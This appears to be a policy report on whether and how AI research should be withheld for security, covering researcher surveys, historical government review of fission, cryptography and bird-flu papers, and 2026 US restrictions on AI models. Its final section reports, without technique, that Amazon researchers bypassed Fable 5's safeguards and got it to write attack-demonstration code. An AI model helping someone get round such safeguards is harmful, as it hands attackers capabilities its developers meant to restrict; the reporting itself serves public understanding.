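Shevlane attributes this outcome to how peer review works. Most papers improve general methods, so a reviewer can rarely connect one to a particular harm. The papers that advance AI most are often the ones conferences most want to publish. Authors also avoid saying anything that might annoy a reviewer. Authors submitting to another conference, ICLR, warned that very advanced AI might escape human control. When a reviewer asked them to address their own paper's implications more carefully, they replaced the warning with a sentence saying they foresaw no negative social impact.

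The Partnership on AI tried to extend responsibility beyond the final review. Its white paper of May 2021, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should disclose more information in their papers and make it normal to discuss the possible consequences of their work.
- Research leaders should consider those consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who identify harmful ones.
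- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review and create a separate process for assessing risky papers.

Considering harm earlier makes sense because a researcher with a finished paper has a strong reason to publish it. But the recommendations are voluntary and do not specify which results to withhold.

By 2022 most large AI conferences had adopted some version of ethics review. Language processing conferences asked for impact statements and used ethics reviewers. ICLR encouraged statements and let reviewers flag papers, while ICML expected authors to identify and address risks. NeurIPS replaced its compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. None of these rules was designed to keep dangerous capabilities secret, so a government could not assume that conferences had already filtered out security risks.

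### Fewer details from the leading companies

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but described the model's design and training in its paper. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

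Google, whose researchers published the transformer in 2017, also became more restrictive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that they had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. They also said it had become harder to publish work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad beside rivals.

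Some companies have also restricted access to finished models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. This applied the logic of coordinated disclosure to a whole model. By late 2026 companies were refusing to publish some methods of attacking encryption.

### Why outsiders distrust security claims

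A company that withholds research for security can also benefit commercially, and outsiders seldom see how it weighed the two. The details it withholds give some indication of its motive. A company concerned mainly with security would probably hold back details that help attackers, even when they are useless to competitors, and release them once defenders are ready. It would probably hold back anything a competitor could use, however harmless, if its aim were commercial.

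DeepMind's reported embargo looks mostly commercial on this test. It lasts for a fixed time whether or not a paper is dangerous, and an unflattering comparison with a rival's model is not a security threat. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview fits a security motive better because the company gave up customers in the short term, although exclusive access can also raise a product's prestige. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 at first fits a security motive better than its critics acknowledged, since OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019 and eventually gave the model away. But OpenAI was also raising money and moving away from being a non-profit, so it stood to gain from the attention.

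Academics were also suspicious because a laboratory that calls its model dangerous is usually claiming to have built something new and powerful. Researchers compete for credit, and many took the warning about GPT-2 as a boast. Shevlane thinks this makes it difficult for any laboratory to give an honest warning about its own work.

Internal review can also protect a company from criticism. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked the researcher Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected the company of suppressing an inconvenient argument. Gebru left Google in the dispute that followed. If a company blocks a paper and keeps it secret, the public cannot tell whether the paper was dangerous or only embarrassing.

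Consulting an outside body does not solve this problem if the company controls what that body may disclose. Before releasing CTRL in 2019, Salesforce consulted staff at the Partnership on AI and wrote that their advice drew on values from across society. In fact, the staff had supplied a list of questions, which Salesforce answered privately. They did not recommend release, and none of the Partnership's member organisations took part. Salesforce asked the staff to sign confidentiality agreements and refused to show Shevlane its answers.

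Restraint with a commercial motive can still improve security, because a method that a company hides from its competitors is also harder for hostile states to obtain. But a company that withholds research because secrecy is profitable may publish it when openness becomes more profitable, even if the danger is unchanged. In 2019, Nvidia trained a model several times larger than GPT-2 and kept the weights private, a decision that a senior OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. But Nvidia published the training code, which made it easier for others to build such models on its processors.

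### Who has no obligation to hold back

Voluntary restraint binds only those who accept it. OpenAI asked people in its GPT-2 licence to use the model responsibly, but it did not define "responsibly" and apparently never tried to enforce the licence. The Brown students and Salesforce did not consult OpenAI before releasing their own models, and had no duty to. Google also had no duty to ask what its free processing time was for. A foreign laboratory is even less constrained, since it may not share the social ties that led Hugging Face and AI21 to cooperate.

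Limiting publication can put researchers and companies at a disadvantage. The Partnership on AI describes how a competitor might use one group's delay to launch a similar system without any safeguards. A researcher who keeps a discovery private may lose credit for it, and talented young scientists may prefer employers who let them publish everything. Because these disadvantages fall on the cautious, a voluntary norm becomes harder to sustain as competition grows.

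Physicists faced the same difficulty in 1939. Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb and helped arrange for the journal *Physical Review* to delay publishing papers on nuclear fission. The journal recorded when it received each paper so that authors would still get credit for being first. Shevlane recounts that the scheme failed because a French team published the key result in *Nature*.

A legal duty could bind people who ignore a norm, at least within one country, but how many people it would have to bind depends on what it covers. For GPT-2, it would have had to bind any student with a few thousand dollars or a cloud provider willing to help. For GPT-3 in 2020, a rule on weights could have focused on the few organisations with enough processors to train such a model. A rule on papers would have to cover far more people. In 2020, the conference ICML alone accepted more than 1,000 papers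 from nearly 500 organisations, and just over half of them came entirely from academic institutions.

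## What surveys of AI researchers have measured

A government rule on publishing AI papers would affect thousands of researchers, but there is little evidence in their public arguments of how many would accept it. As of early December 2026, no known survey of a broad sample of AI researchers had covered whether publishing their work endangers national security, or whether a government should be able to stop them. The closest evidence dates from 2019 and concerns a much milder kind of review.

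### The 2019 question on prepublication review

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a survey of researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest general machine learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, and 524 (17%) replied. They published the full results in 2021 and a summary in 2022.

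Respondents rated how much they agreed that machine learning institutions, including firms, governments and universities, should practise prepublication review. This was defined as "a strong norm or policy" of holding "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about "the ethical implications of publication". In total, 59% agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. The summary does not separate opponents from people with no firm view among the other 41%.

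Someone could agree with that statement and still reject every form of government-backed review. The definition requires a discussion but gives nobody the power to stop a paper, so a laboratory could seriously debate a paper's implications, publish it unchanged and still meet the standard. Governments appear in the definition only as organisations that do research. It covers ethics in general, including bias and privacy, but does not mention national security.

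Support for review was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety and among those who wanted the field to give it higher priority. These are correlations, so they do not show that learning about safety makes anyone favour review. Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and 68% of respondents wanted more emphasis on it.

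Because the response rate was low, it is uncertain whether a majority of everyone contacted would have agreed. If 48% of the people who did not reply would have agreed, support among everyone contacted would have been just under 50% (0.17 × 59 + 0.83 × 48 ≈ 49.9). Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. Nobody knows whether these differences raised or lowered the level of support the survey found.

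### What respondents wanted to share

Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was to share different parts of a research project. Each respondent rated three parts, chosen at random from seven, on a scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". For a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the strictest answer, compared with only 22% for the trained model. Respondents thought researchers should almost always share their results and a detailed description of their methods, but most would only encourage them to share code, training data and models.

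The 22% figure is a poor measure of caution, because a respondent who sees no danger in releasing a model may still think release should be optional, perhaps because the training data are private or an employer wants to sell access. Since the parts were assigned at random, the 84% figure and the 59% support for review should describe the same population, so at least 43% of respondents (84 + 59 − 100) must have held both views. Those people evidently did not think review meant hiding a paper's basic idea.

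### Which institutions respondents trusted

Support for a government-backed review would probably depend on which body ran it. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's interest if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, and the Partnership on AI scored 1.89. Respondents had relatively little trust in the militaries of the countries where they worked, whereas the American public rated the US military among the most trustworthy organisations. The summary gives no score for civilian government agencies, which might run the review.

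Respondents objected more to some kinds of government security work than to others. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics.

The item closest to national security was about how important it is for technology companies and governments to carefully manage the risks of competition between the United States and China. Researchers gave it an average of 1.77 out of 3, the lowest score among 13 issues, while the American public gave it 2.52. Zhang and colleagues warn that the wording may explain the low score, because some respondents may have thought the risk was real but doubted that companies and governments would reduce it.

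Researchers gave all these answers in 2019, three years before ChatGPT and almost seven years before AI helped to find the critical PHP flaws. The respondents were only part of the field, and opinion could have shifted substantially in either direction since then.

### Later surveys

Later researchers asked about misuse, open models and regulation, usually in separate questions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) and *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) consulted selected experts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) contacted published researchers across the field and has the largest sample.

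| Survey | When people answered | Who could take part | Responses analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Authors of at least two recent papers at NLP venues | 327, about 5% of those eligible |
| Kaffee and colleagues | April–June 2022 | Anyone in NLP who saw the invitation online | 48 |
| Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | 92 invited experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society | 51, or 55% of those invited |
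| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 4,260, or 4% of those invited |

In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 59% of the NLP researchers who took a side agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Only 41% thought governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems. So at least roughly 18% thought such releases were wrong but did not want governments to regulate the field. Michael and colleagues intended the regulation question to cover any rules at all, so that it would be easy to agree with, and they interpreted the answers as general scepticism about government.

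Concern about misuse does not always change what researchers do. In a small survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. People who volunteer for a survey on dual use are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are, so researchers in the field as a whole may do less to prevent misuse.

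In the 2023 expert survey, which came closest to repeating the 2019 question, 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build AGI should review research internally before publishing it. The rise from 59% does not show a trend, because Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance and asked only about a few companies. Even this group was less supportive of involving the government. Notifying a government body before deploying a model was among the five least supported of 50 proposals, although its average score was positive, at 0.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. Some respondents (13.7%) disagreed with a proposal against unsafe open-sourcing.

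Most respondents to the 2024 survey wanted advanced AI models to be open source. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "open source" undefined, so some respondents may have had only open weights in mind. The survey statement also didn't mention any dangers of openness. Respondents were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for healthcare or education.

AI researchers' answers on risk varied greatly with how the question was asked. When asked for their single greatest worry, 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer, while 1.2% named security and 0.2% geopolitics. But when respondents could pick several harms from a list, 59% chose increased cybercrime, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The low figures for security don't show that few researchers see a risk, because a researcher who worries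 most about unemployment may still think that publishing some papers is dangerous.

Many researchers may not belong to either camp. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. They also cite a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, who shared the public's desire for more regulation, though that could mean anything from privacy rules to control of research.

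Surveys from 2025 and 2026 have covered related topics, but they have not measured whether AI researchers think publishing their work is a national security risk. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) is about whether conferences should make reviews and rejected papers public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) deals with security directly, but its 111 respondents were national security professionals, including some technical experts, and do not represent AI researchers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll on the website YouCongress in which AI experts were split on banning future open-source models that could help create weapons of mass destruction. Respondents had to assume that the models were dangerous, so the poll did not measure their views on the hardest factual question, which is whether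 a given model is dangerous.

### Why letters and quotations cannot fill the gap

An open letter can't establish what percentage of people agree with it, because it doesn't record how many read it and didn't sign. The 1,324 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could be most of those who read it or a small fraction. Colleagues who disagreed could not sign against it, and some who agreed may not have signed because they feared their employer's reaction.

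The letter in defence of open weights is even weaker evidence of researchers' views because, as SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* notes, companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare signed it. A company's signature does not show how its researchers would vote. Letters also combine several claims that a signatory must accept or reject together. Someone who agreed only with the letter's opposition to a ban might still have signed the text that Microsoft (2026) published.

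Forum posts overrepresent people who like to post. Among the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022, 18% posted routinely on Twitter, while 58% followed it but seldom posted. Press quotations are also unrepresentative, because journalists look for prominent people and often want one from each side. An article that quotes one supporter and one opponent of secrecy would read much the same whether researchers were evenly divided or split nine to one.

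Researchers themselves can misjudge their field as a result. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict one another's answers. On average, respondents expected 47% to agree that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. Their predictions were much more accurate on the ethics of releasing easily misused systems, where they expected 57% to agree and 59% did. Public debate can therefore give a fair impression of opinion on some questions, but a survey is needed to tell which ones.

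### How answers may differ between groups

University researchers made up 77% of the 2024 sample and 73% of the 2022 one, so any difference between their views and those of industry researchers could distort the totals. The 2019 survey found no significant difference between the two groups on what to share. But in 2022, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence over NLP, compared with 58% of researchers in industry. The two groups might therefore disagree more about who should control publication than about what to publish.

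In the 2023 expert survey, respondents from AGI laboratories supported the proposed safety practices more strongly on average than academics did (1.54 against 1.16 on the scale from −2 to 2), which suggests that company researchers do not always want fewer rules. But the laboratory respondents were selected individuals, and some of their employers already followed several of the practices.

Most samples contain few researchers in China. They made up 3% of respondents in the 2022 survey, although 9% of the members of the main NLP association were in China. In 2024, they made up 8% of respondents who gave a country, and the questionnaire was available only in English. Location can matter even for technical opinions. In 2022, 61% of respondents in the United States thought that a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Opinions on national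 security could differ more, because respondents in different countries would have different nations in mind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts about AI risks and predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority.

The surveys include almost no cryptographers. O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language, and the 2019 sample came from machine learning conferences. Cryptographers know which systems a result would break and how long it would take to replace them, though AI specialists may know better what a model can do. Cryptographers' tradition of testing systems in public might make them hostile to secrecy, but their familiarity with coordinated disclosure might make them more willing to accept a short delay.

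### A question that would measure the division

A better survey would sample each of these groups separately and follow up with some of the people who did not reply. About 400 answers from each group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between any two groups. At the 2019 response rate, getting that many would mean inviting about 2,400 people per group.

The survey questions would need to avoid suggesting an answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the objection that a survey of 2,778 researchers on AI's future may have been biased towards alarm. Respondents would also need options between full openness and secrecy. In the 2025 survey on peer review, only 25–40% of respondents supported fully open policies, depending on the policy, but 85–90% supported policies that were at least partly open.

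Each respondent would consider one case, chosen at random: a paper on a cheaper way to train AI models, the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws, or a working method of breaking a widely used encryption system. The survey would then ask about the facts, the threshold for action and the authority to act, with "don't know" as an option each time:

1. Compared with withholding this work for one year, would publishing it now make an attack causing at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in your country more likely, less likely or about equally likely over the next five years?
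2. Taking account of the benefits of publishing it now, should the work appear in full immediately, appear in part, go first to people who can build defences, or stay unpublished for the year?
3. If the authors disagree with that choice, who should be able to overrule them: nobody, their employer, an independent scientific body or a government agency?

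## Forms of government review, and what happened when they were tried

A government that wants to influence what researchers publish has options ranging from asking to see a manuscript to seeking a court order against it. The table lists these forms of review from weakest to strongest, based on what can happen to someone who refuses.

| Form | If a researcher refuses | Whom it can bind | Main cases |
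|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary submission | Nothing | Nobody | Fission papers from 1940; the Public Cryptography Study Group of 1981 |
| Condition on public funding | The funder can refuse or end a grant | Researchers who take the money | Cryptography grants of 1980–81; the bird flu papers of 2011–12 |
| Export licence | Prosecution | Anyone who sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreigners | The Bernstein litigation over encryption code |
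| Secrecy order or classification | Prosecution | Patent applicants; people who hold government secrets | George Davida's encryption device, 1978 |
| Court injunction | Punishment for contempt of court | The publisher named in the order | *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article, 1979 |

The ranking is rough, since an export rule that nobody enforces may deter a researcher less than the loss of a grant.

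### Voluntary submission

Leo Szilard's 1939 attempt to keep nuclear fission research out of the journals failed when a French team published anyway, but a second attempt worked. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed that American journals send sensitive papers to a committee of scientists before publication. In June two physicists announced in *Physical Review* that they had made element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British colleagues protested that German scientists could read it. The editors agreed to Breit's plan. The committee belonged to the National Research Council, a private body that advises the government, and could not compel anyone. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, Henry Smyth called the arrangement very successful and stressed that it was voluntary.

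Circumstances made voluntary restraint easier. *Physical Review* received papers on plutonium in early 1941 and printed them in 1946 with their original dates, so the authors kept their credit. The French team had broken up when Germany invaded France. The American government then recruited most of the relevant physicists for secret war work, and Smyth wrote that the committee soon had almost nothing to review. Physicists had to withhold papers voluntarily for only a year or two before official secrecy took over.

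By withholding fission papers, the committee also revealed that it had something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that such papers had vanished from foreign journals, concluded that their authors were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

Cryptographers were harder to persuade. In 1977 a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warned it that papers at an upcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the society went ahead with the symposium. Some students had their supervisors present their papers to make sure they had their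 universities' legal backing. The government took no action, and the NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory submission and rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The one they recommended worked as follows:

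1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and then decide which research areas to cover.
2. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal.
3. The NSA would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
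5. Authors and publishers could ignore the outcome.

Only George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, refused to endorse the plan. He argued in a minority report that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that cryptography needed government control. Review did not become compulsory for papers, although the government later used export rules against encryption code.

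By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It saw a security problem in two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases ended. The figures cover only papers that authors chose to submit, so they exclude any sensitive work the NSA never saw. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a radical breakthrough, would be published without the agency seeing it. It also disliked reviewing manuscripts while journals were already considering them.

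A later dispute showed how easily the scheme could be defeated. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. John Gilmore, a programmer who had not agreed to withhold the paper, got a copy and posted it online.

### Conditions on public funding

A funder can ask researchers for more than they would agree to voluntarily. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research, agreed to show the NSA its cryptography proposals, but warned that it would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption system. It thought publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men talk to the NSA about funding instead.

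The NSF funded them anyway, but a clause in Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to the same clause. It considered the clause contrary to its policy, and also unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

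Under terms like these, nobody reviews a result until the researcher recognises that it is sensitive. The terms also do not bind privately funded researchers, who do much of the leading research in AI.

The bird flu case also involved public money, but the review was only advisory. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health, separately altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Both journals delayed publication anyway. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day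 pause in such experiments.

The board's advice depended on the government finding a way to give the missing details to public health scientists who needed them. Officials never found one, in part because of export controls and freedom-of-information law. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. At the end of March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's ferrets had not died from catching the virus through the air, and the board had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help people who monitor outbreaks. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had set up the meeting to favour publication. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

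The board's first decision may have been reasonable despite the reversal, because by March it had better information and different options. In December it could hope for partial publication, with the rest shared privately with the right scientists, but by March it had to choose between releasing everything to the public and sharing it with almost no one.

### Export licences

Export rules can apply to publication because they cover knowledge as well as goods. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export", as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains. Posting the same material online could then amount to exporting it everywhere.

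In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. The department classed his work as a munition that needed an export licence. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the department then gave up its claim over the paper but not over the code. It had made a similar distinction for the engineer Philip Karn, who could export a printed book containing encryption code but not a floppy disk holding the same code.

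A district judge ruled for Bernstein. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could hear the case. Before that hearing, in January 2000, the government changed the rules to let people post encryption source code once they had notified officials. That made the case less urgent, and a judge dismissed it in 2003.

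Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but his case left no binding precedent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says its 1990s litigation helped establish that "code is speech". In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his revised bird flu manuscript to *Science*, because European rules controlled technology related to dangerous viruses. He objected but applied, and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, rejecting the argument that the work was exempt as basic research. An appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without settling whether the work was exempt.

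### Secrecy orders and classification

Davida had a personal reason to distrust the NSA when he wrote his dissent. In October 1977, his university had applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. According to Wallerstein, the office did not tell him why, when the order would end, or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After widely reported protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

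Such orders apply to patent applications, so an author who publishes without seeking a patent is not subject to them. They tend to last longer than Davida's experience suggests. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks them, counted more than 5,000 in force in 2020. Newspapers reported on few of these.

An American official can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which leaves out a paper that a private researcher writes with private money. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because under the Atomic Energy Act information about their design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI.

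### A court injunction against a magazine

The main test of the Atomic Energy Act came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin. The Department of Energy saw a draft, concluded that it contained secret information and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and in March the government asked a federal court to block publication.

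Judge Robert Warren reluctantly granted the injunction, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no reason why readers needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, told the court that the article contained design concepts absent from the public literature. Scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory answered that a competent person could find the essentials in open sources. Warren could not settle that dispute himself, so he based his decision on the size of the possible harm.

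The order bound only the magazine. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California, set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The appeals court never ruled, so Warren's order is a poor guide to what a higher court would allow.

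### What US law allows now

Three bodies of law limit what a U.S. government reviewer could do to an AI paper. They protect papers well and company research less well, and they may hardly protect model weights at all.

The strongest protection for publication is the courts' hostility to prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the government can almost never stop a publication in advance, though it suggested that the sailing dates of troopships in wartime would be an exception. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused, by six votes to three, to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The justices in the majority wrote separately, and no single test won five votes. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government surely could not prove that about a paper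 on cheaper ways to train models, but it might be able to for a working attack on the encryption that banks use. Judge Warren distinguished the hydrogen bomb case from the *New York Times* case partly because Congress had passed a statute on nuclear secrets, and the government could not make that argument in a case about AI.

A system that makes authors ask permission to publish must meet further requirements. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt access to a judge, and it required the censor to go to court and prove the case. The judges who sided with Bernstein found that the encryption rules lacked such safeguards. However, people can give up some of this protection by agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the court held that a former intelligence officer who had promised to submit his writing for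 review had to keep that promise. AI researchers who accept security clearances may be bound in the same way.

Federal policy on science adds a second limit. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would hold back science and weaken American technology enough to harm national security (National Academies, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). Three years later President Reagan issued NSDD-189, under which officials may restrict publication of federally funded fundamental research only by classifying the work or where a statute allows it. The directive distinguishes fundamental from proprietary research, so it easily covers a university group with an NSF grant but is hard to apply to a company that decides paper by paper what to release. A president could also revoke the directive without asking Congress.

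The third limit is in the export rules. The Commerce Department's regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that someone has made public without restricting its further spread, except for some encryption software. They also do not apply to manuscripts submitted to a journal or conference for publication. A separate exclusion for fundamental research applies only to the extent that researchers are free to publish, so a university that gave a government agency a veto over its papers might lose it. Voluntary review that led only to advice would not raise the same problem.

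Whether these protections cover model weights is unsettled. Judges treated source code as speech because programmers read it to learn how something works, and nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. But the exclusion for published software does not depend on whether the software is speech. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable models, with an exemption for weights that developers had already published. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

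### China's draft export controls

China's draft export controls, though broad, also exempt public work. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

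The exemption helps with technology that is already public. It is less clear whether it helps a researcher who is about to publish a listed technology for the first time, which is when prepublication review matters. American rules address this by protecting a manuscript from the day its author submits it. An American author can also sue, whereas Chinese courts do not strike down regulations for violating freedom of speech.

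The Chinese draft is more lenient in one respect. It covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. In June 2026 the American government had used its export rules to block that kind of use.

### In 2026 the US government restricted models

Apart from the disputed requests about encryption research, the American government's interventions in 2026 concerned access to models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The NSA's director would decide which models had strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they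 would choose together with officials. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models, and it does not mention research papers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only selected security partners received Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one recipient without changing the general rules. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Because Anthropic could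 not check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration and Anthropic described the danger very differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claim that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

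Anthropic later gave details in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon had reported that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code to demonstrate an attack on one of them. Anthropic tried eight other models, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told AP (2026) that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. If Anthropic and Stamos were right, the bypass, though real, gave attackers no help they could not have got from other models.

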